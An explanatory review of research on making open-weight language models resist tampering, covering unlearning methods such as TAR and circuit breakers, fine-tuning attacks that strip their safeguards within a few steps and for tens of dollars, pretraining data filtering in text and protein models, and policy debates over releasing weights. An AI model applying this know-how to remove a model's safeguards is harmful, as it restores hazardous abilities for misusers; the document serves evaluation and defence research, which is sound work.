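Re-testing one or two defences cannot show which method is best. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods for unlearning biology knowledge on the same Llama 3 chat model. They saved eight versions of the model while training it with each method and added the TAR team's own release, for a total of 65 models. They then ran 11 attacks on these models. Five used prompts, and six changed the model's weights or internal activity.

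They graded each model before attack with an unlearning score:

score = (fall in WMDP score − fall in usefulness) / (original WMDP score − chance)

A perfect method scores 1 and the unmodified model scores 0. Half of the usefulness measure comes from a test of written conversation and half from two multiple-choice tests. The table shows the best version of each of the four main methods. The biology scores are percentages.

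| Method | Biology before attack | Biology after the strongest tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70 | 71 | 0.00 |
| TAR | 28 | 36 | 0.09 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 65 | 0.78 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 66 | 0.96 |

Among the eight methods, TAR was the most resistant to tampering but had the lowest unlearning score. Circuit breakers had the highest score but ranked sixth in resistance. RMU ranked second in resistance and fourth in score, and RepNoise ranked fifth in both. For every method that left the model useful, some fine-tuning attack of at most 16 steps removed more than 30 points of protection. For six of the eight methods, a single step removed more than 25 points. Che and colleagues call TAR's resistance "unremarkable" because its models could barely write fluent text.

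That verdict depends heavily on the conversation test, where TAR fell from 0.78 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qi and colleagues measured a much smaller fall for the October model on their own conversation test, from 6.8 to 5.3 out of 10, so the exact score of 0.09 deserves little confidence. Still, both groups found many nonsensical replies, and both found that TAR performed far better on multiple-choice questions than when it had to write.

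Che and colleagues also wanted to show that tampering is a good way to test closed models. Testing with hostile prompts shows only that a model can behave at least as badly as its worst reply so far, and someone else may find a better prompt. Fine-tuning can serve as a harsher test. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried private attacks unknown to the people who had built the defences, and the pattern held for 60 of the 65. If a model reveals little even after fine-tuning, its developer has some reason to expect that new prompts will not extract much either. However, all 65 models derive from one eight-billion-parameter Llama, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

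*TamperBench* covers a wider range of models, but it tests a different kind of safeguard, refusals, and doesn't measure whether TAR can suppress biological knowledge. The team attacked 21 models in nine ways, with 40 trials of each attack on each model to find the most damaging settings. They discarded any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost its knowledge poses little threat. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. The worst attack on every model raised this score above 0.74.

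Five of the 21 were defended versions of the Llama 3 chat model, including TAR and circuit breakers. RMU and RepNoise were not among them. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, while circuit breakers brought no clear improvement. But the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from incorrect answers. The team also trained TAR from scratch on three models. TAR reduced average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama 3 chat model and had no effect on the other two.

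TAR did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and mostly harmless data. A version the team had tuned against this attack cut harmfulness on the Llama 3 chat model from 0.39 to 0.22, but it was still largely ineffective against the full-strength attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that safeguards built against fine-tuning, including TAR, were weaker against simpler methods that need no training, though TAR generally held up better than SEAM, the rival defence tested.

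Claims for other methods, like those for TAR, have shrunk under outside testing. *TamperBench* cites a review by Casper and colleagues, who observed that designers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in outside tests is several hundred. Few companies that release large open-weight models publish tampering tests. Casper and colleagues found none in most of the technical reports for leading models, and Che and colleagues note that Meta reported none in its safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

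## Data filtering and the debate over releasing weights, 2024 to 2026

The day after the TAR paper came out, the technology magazine WIRED covered it in *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI* (Knight, 2024). Mantas Mazeika, one of the project's leaders, told the magazine that he wanted to make attacks difficult enough to deter most adversaries. Peter Henderson, who later co-authored the critical re-test, welcomed the work. Stella Biderman, the head of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open language models, disagreed with the approach. She said that developers worried about a model's knowledge of weapons should change the training data rather than the finished model.

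The re-test by Qi and colleagues strengthened her case, because it suggested that the hazardous knowledge was still in the TAR model's weights. Data filtering is meant to avoid this problem by removing hazardous material from the training data before a model is first trained. An attacker should then have much less to recover and would have to train the model on the subject, which ought to take longer than recovering knowledge already in the weights.

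### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a year after the WIRED article. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the University of Oxford, credit Biderman with the original idea. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on complete data and others on filtered data.

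Their filter began with a list of terms drawn from hazardous biology papers. The stricter version discarded every document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. For the last part of training, a less strict version passed the flagged documents to a small language model and kept those the model classified as harmless. This second check used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

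O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in the WMDP biology test, which provides most of the evidence about TAR. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%, well above chance. They dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the choices side by side. Earlier studies used the original questions, so some of the knowledge that attackers seemed to recover may have been the models' skill at guessing.

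On the version of the test without visible answer choices, the filtered models scored at chance. The team then fine-tuned them on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens, and reported that they resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breakers. The filtered models showed no decline in general ability.

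O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train, and because re-tests had already found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model. Their tenfold figure compares filtering with circuit breakers, used alone or with another kind of adversarial training. They describe circuit breakers as the best earlier method for tamper resistance, but Che and colleagues ranked circuit breakers sixth of eight methods on resistance and TAR first. The TAR paper claims resistance to only hundreds of fine-tuning steps, so filtering probably lasts longer, but this experiment did not measure how much longer.

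Even stricter filtering also can't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in its prompt. When the team gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they did well on questions about hazardous biology. An attacker could exploit this by connecting the model to a search tool, although he could also search for the information himself. Adding circuit breakers stopped the models from using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

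Filtering also does not work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not resist fine-tuning any more consistently than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering could replace TAR's treatment of hazardous knowledge but not its attempt to preserve refusals.

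Companies have tried filtering too. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. On a test of harmful capabilities, this cut the model's margin above random guessing by a third, without harming useful abilities. OpenAI's own researchers found that the filtering they had applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't tell why one attempt succeeds and another fails.

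### What it costs to relearn

In a University of Oxford press release (2025), Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". He and his co-authors are more careful in their paper, where they concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues hope instead that attackers will struggle to get suitable data. They note that building the WMDP test and its training texts cost over $200,000, and they expect that really dangerous material would be harder still to collect. They don't know how good an attacker's data has to be.

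In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that the computing for an attack like the longest one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and certainly less than $100, for someone who already had the data and knew how to use it.

Their own study, published in October 2026, concerns a field where the data is mostly public. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and filtering the training data has been their main safeguard. The makers of ESM3 left a large set of viral proteins out of the data for its open version. The makers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA instead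 of proteins, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering worked better as the models grew. The unfiltered models' predictions of viral mutations improved by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect, while the filtered models' predictions improved by only 0.071. The two gains were almost identical for non-viral proteins. Most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models had learned best.

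Then the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, and nearly all the lost performance returned. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict hidden parts of viral proteins took between $47 and $79 of computing. At the same prices, the cost is about $15 for a model with 650 million weights and between $1 and $1.50 for one with 150 million. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but they tested no model with more than 3 billion weights and trained only one of each kind. They also measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

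They conclude that filtering can suppress a chosen ability but is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers or governments may also need to control access to the models or the data. One result favours controlling data. When the team left out only some viral families, the models generally did worse on those families and not on others, so training on the remaining families had not made up for the missing data.

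Mazeika and Henderson reached a similar view of filtering in a study of Evo 2. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes the study for a general audience. Fine-tuning quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge, and the model already contained some useful signals before any fine-tuning. Lack of skill may also be becoming less of an obstacle to tampering with such models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from biological models.

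### Models that behave alike but relearn at different speeds

The case for filtering assumes that a model without the relevant information will be slow to learn it. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, and his colleagues challenged this in October 2026. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* shows that two models can answer every input identically and still relearn at very different speeds.

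One of the paper's examples needs only two weights, a and b. The model multiplies them by its input x, which is either 1 or −1, and the attacker wants the output to equal x:

output = a · b · x

Suppose one copy has a = 0 and b = 1, and another has both weights at 0. Both copies output 0 for every input, so no test of their behaviour could tell them apart, and their outputs contain no information about the right answer. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. In the first copy, raising a moves the output towards x, and a single step can reach the right answer. In the second copy, a small change to either weight doesn't affect the output because the other is still 0, so fine-tuning leaves both weights at 0.

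Real models are far more complicated, but they too can have different weights and the same behaviour. Rosati and colleagues changed the weights of the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* without changing their answers. They then fine-tuned each version on WMDP biology for 293 steps. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

| Model | Material used in the attack | Material held back |
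|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, altered weights | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, altered weights | 61.5 | 42.7 |

With altered weights, the filtered model learned the attack material as well as the original unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model, with its weights altered, learned more slowly than the original filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous text. The filtered model's advantage in the original comparison may therefore be partly due to the particular weights that training happened to produce.

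In one passage Rosati and colleagues go further and call the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* simply an artefact of this kind. Their results don't support that strong a claim. On the held-back material, which is the better test of knowledge, the filtered model still scored six points below the original unfiltered one after it was altered. Each model had only three runs, and the results varied a lot between runs, so that gap could be real or due to chance. The attack was also much shorter than the 10,000-step attack in the earlier study.

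The paper's closing discussion makes a narrower and more convincing claim. Filtering and unlearning can be useful, but proving that information is missing does not guarantee slow relearning. Such a guarantee also requires showing that no low-compute change to the weights would speed up the attack. The same requirement applies to TAR, since an attacker can alter the model's weights before fine-tuning.

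### Durable safeguards in policy documents

Governments were already debating open weights when TAR appeared. In July 2024, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, had published a report advising the government to monitor the risks without restricting open weights for the time being. The agency considered it unclear how much open models added to the information about biological and chemical threats that people could find through closed models and search engines. It was more concerned about biological design tools, which might create new information, whereas chatbots mostly repeat what is already available.

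California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from copies that other people had fine-tuned. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

NIST, the US standards agency, took a voluntary approach. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of its guidelines, calls safeguards "often brittle" and notes that few techniques exist for judging them under realistic conditions. Its example of brittleness is a hostile prompt that gets past a model's refusals, not fine-tuning. But its advice on testing also covers open weights. NIST says developers should consider every level of access an attacker might have, including direct access to the model's parameters, and should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. NIST also notes that causing serious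 harm often takes materials and equipment as well as a model, and that controls on materials and equipment may matter more.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can withdraw every copy. This concern appears in the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which O'Brien and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. The UK AI Security Institute ranks two techniques among the most important for open-weight models: curating the training data to reduce the risk, and auditing the model with full access before release to measure the risk that remains. The institute also considers other techniques useful and says new research could change the ranking.

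All these documents address the problem TAR was meant to solve, but that alone does not show that TAR influenced them. Research papers about policy are more likely to discuss TAR explicitly. Casper and colleagues, writing in August 2026, cite it as one of several methods that train a model against simulated tampering, and criticise them all for covering too narrow a range of attacks. They suggest using more varied attacks, training for longer, or building in resistance during the model's initial training. They also suggest studying filtered models to learn what real ignorance looks like inside a network, then designing better unlearning methods that imitate it. But they acknowledge that methods applied after initial training may be unable to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

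### What developers do at release

A developer can also test a model on the assumption that its safeguards will fail. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared the result with other models. The fine-tuned version fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its threshold for high risk, and this contributed to the decision to release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

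This approach measures what an attacker would have after removing a safeguard, so it doesn't depend on how long the safeguard lasts. But it can justify a release only while the strongest version an attacker could make is still acceptably weak. A more capable model might fail the same test, and the developer would then need either to find a durable safeguard or to keep the weights private. The result also depends on how well the company's staff imitate an attacker, who will have more time and may later have better methods.

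Developers can also release a model in stages, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling in July 2026. In the general approach Casper and colleagues describe, a developer first gives access to a small group, watches for unexpected uses, and improves the safeguards before publishing the weights. The developer can reverse its decision to release the model only before the weights are published.

Some technical methods fall between releasing a model's weights and withholding them. A company could publish most of a model and keep some of its layers on its own servers, so nobody could run it without the company's help. However, an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and constantly exchanging data with the company's servers slows the model down. Releasing an encrypted model is even less practical, since current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights. Neither method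 is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the complete model on their own.

### The case for openness and the case against

Open weights let researchers study a model without its maker's permission. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release allowed independent safety research on a system close to the best of its time. They also expect openness to spread control over AI beyond a few companies.

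Research on tamper resistance itself supports this argument. Qi and colleagues could find the faults in TAR because its authors had released their models, and Rosati and colleagues could challenge *Deep Ignorance* for the same reason. Maiwald and colleagues, by contrast, withheld their models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code to limit misuse, which makes their results harder to check.

The case against releasing weights is that it can cause harm no one can undo. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They cite estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may soon be available to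 everyone.

Better safeguards have not yet made attacks much more expensive. Casper and colleagues write that an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning. That computing cost would deter hardly any of the adversaries Mazeika had in mind. Any real deterrent would have to come from the difficulty of obtaining the right data, and for viral proteins most of that data is already public.
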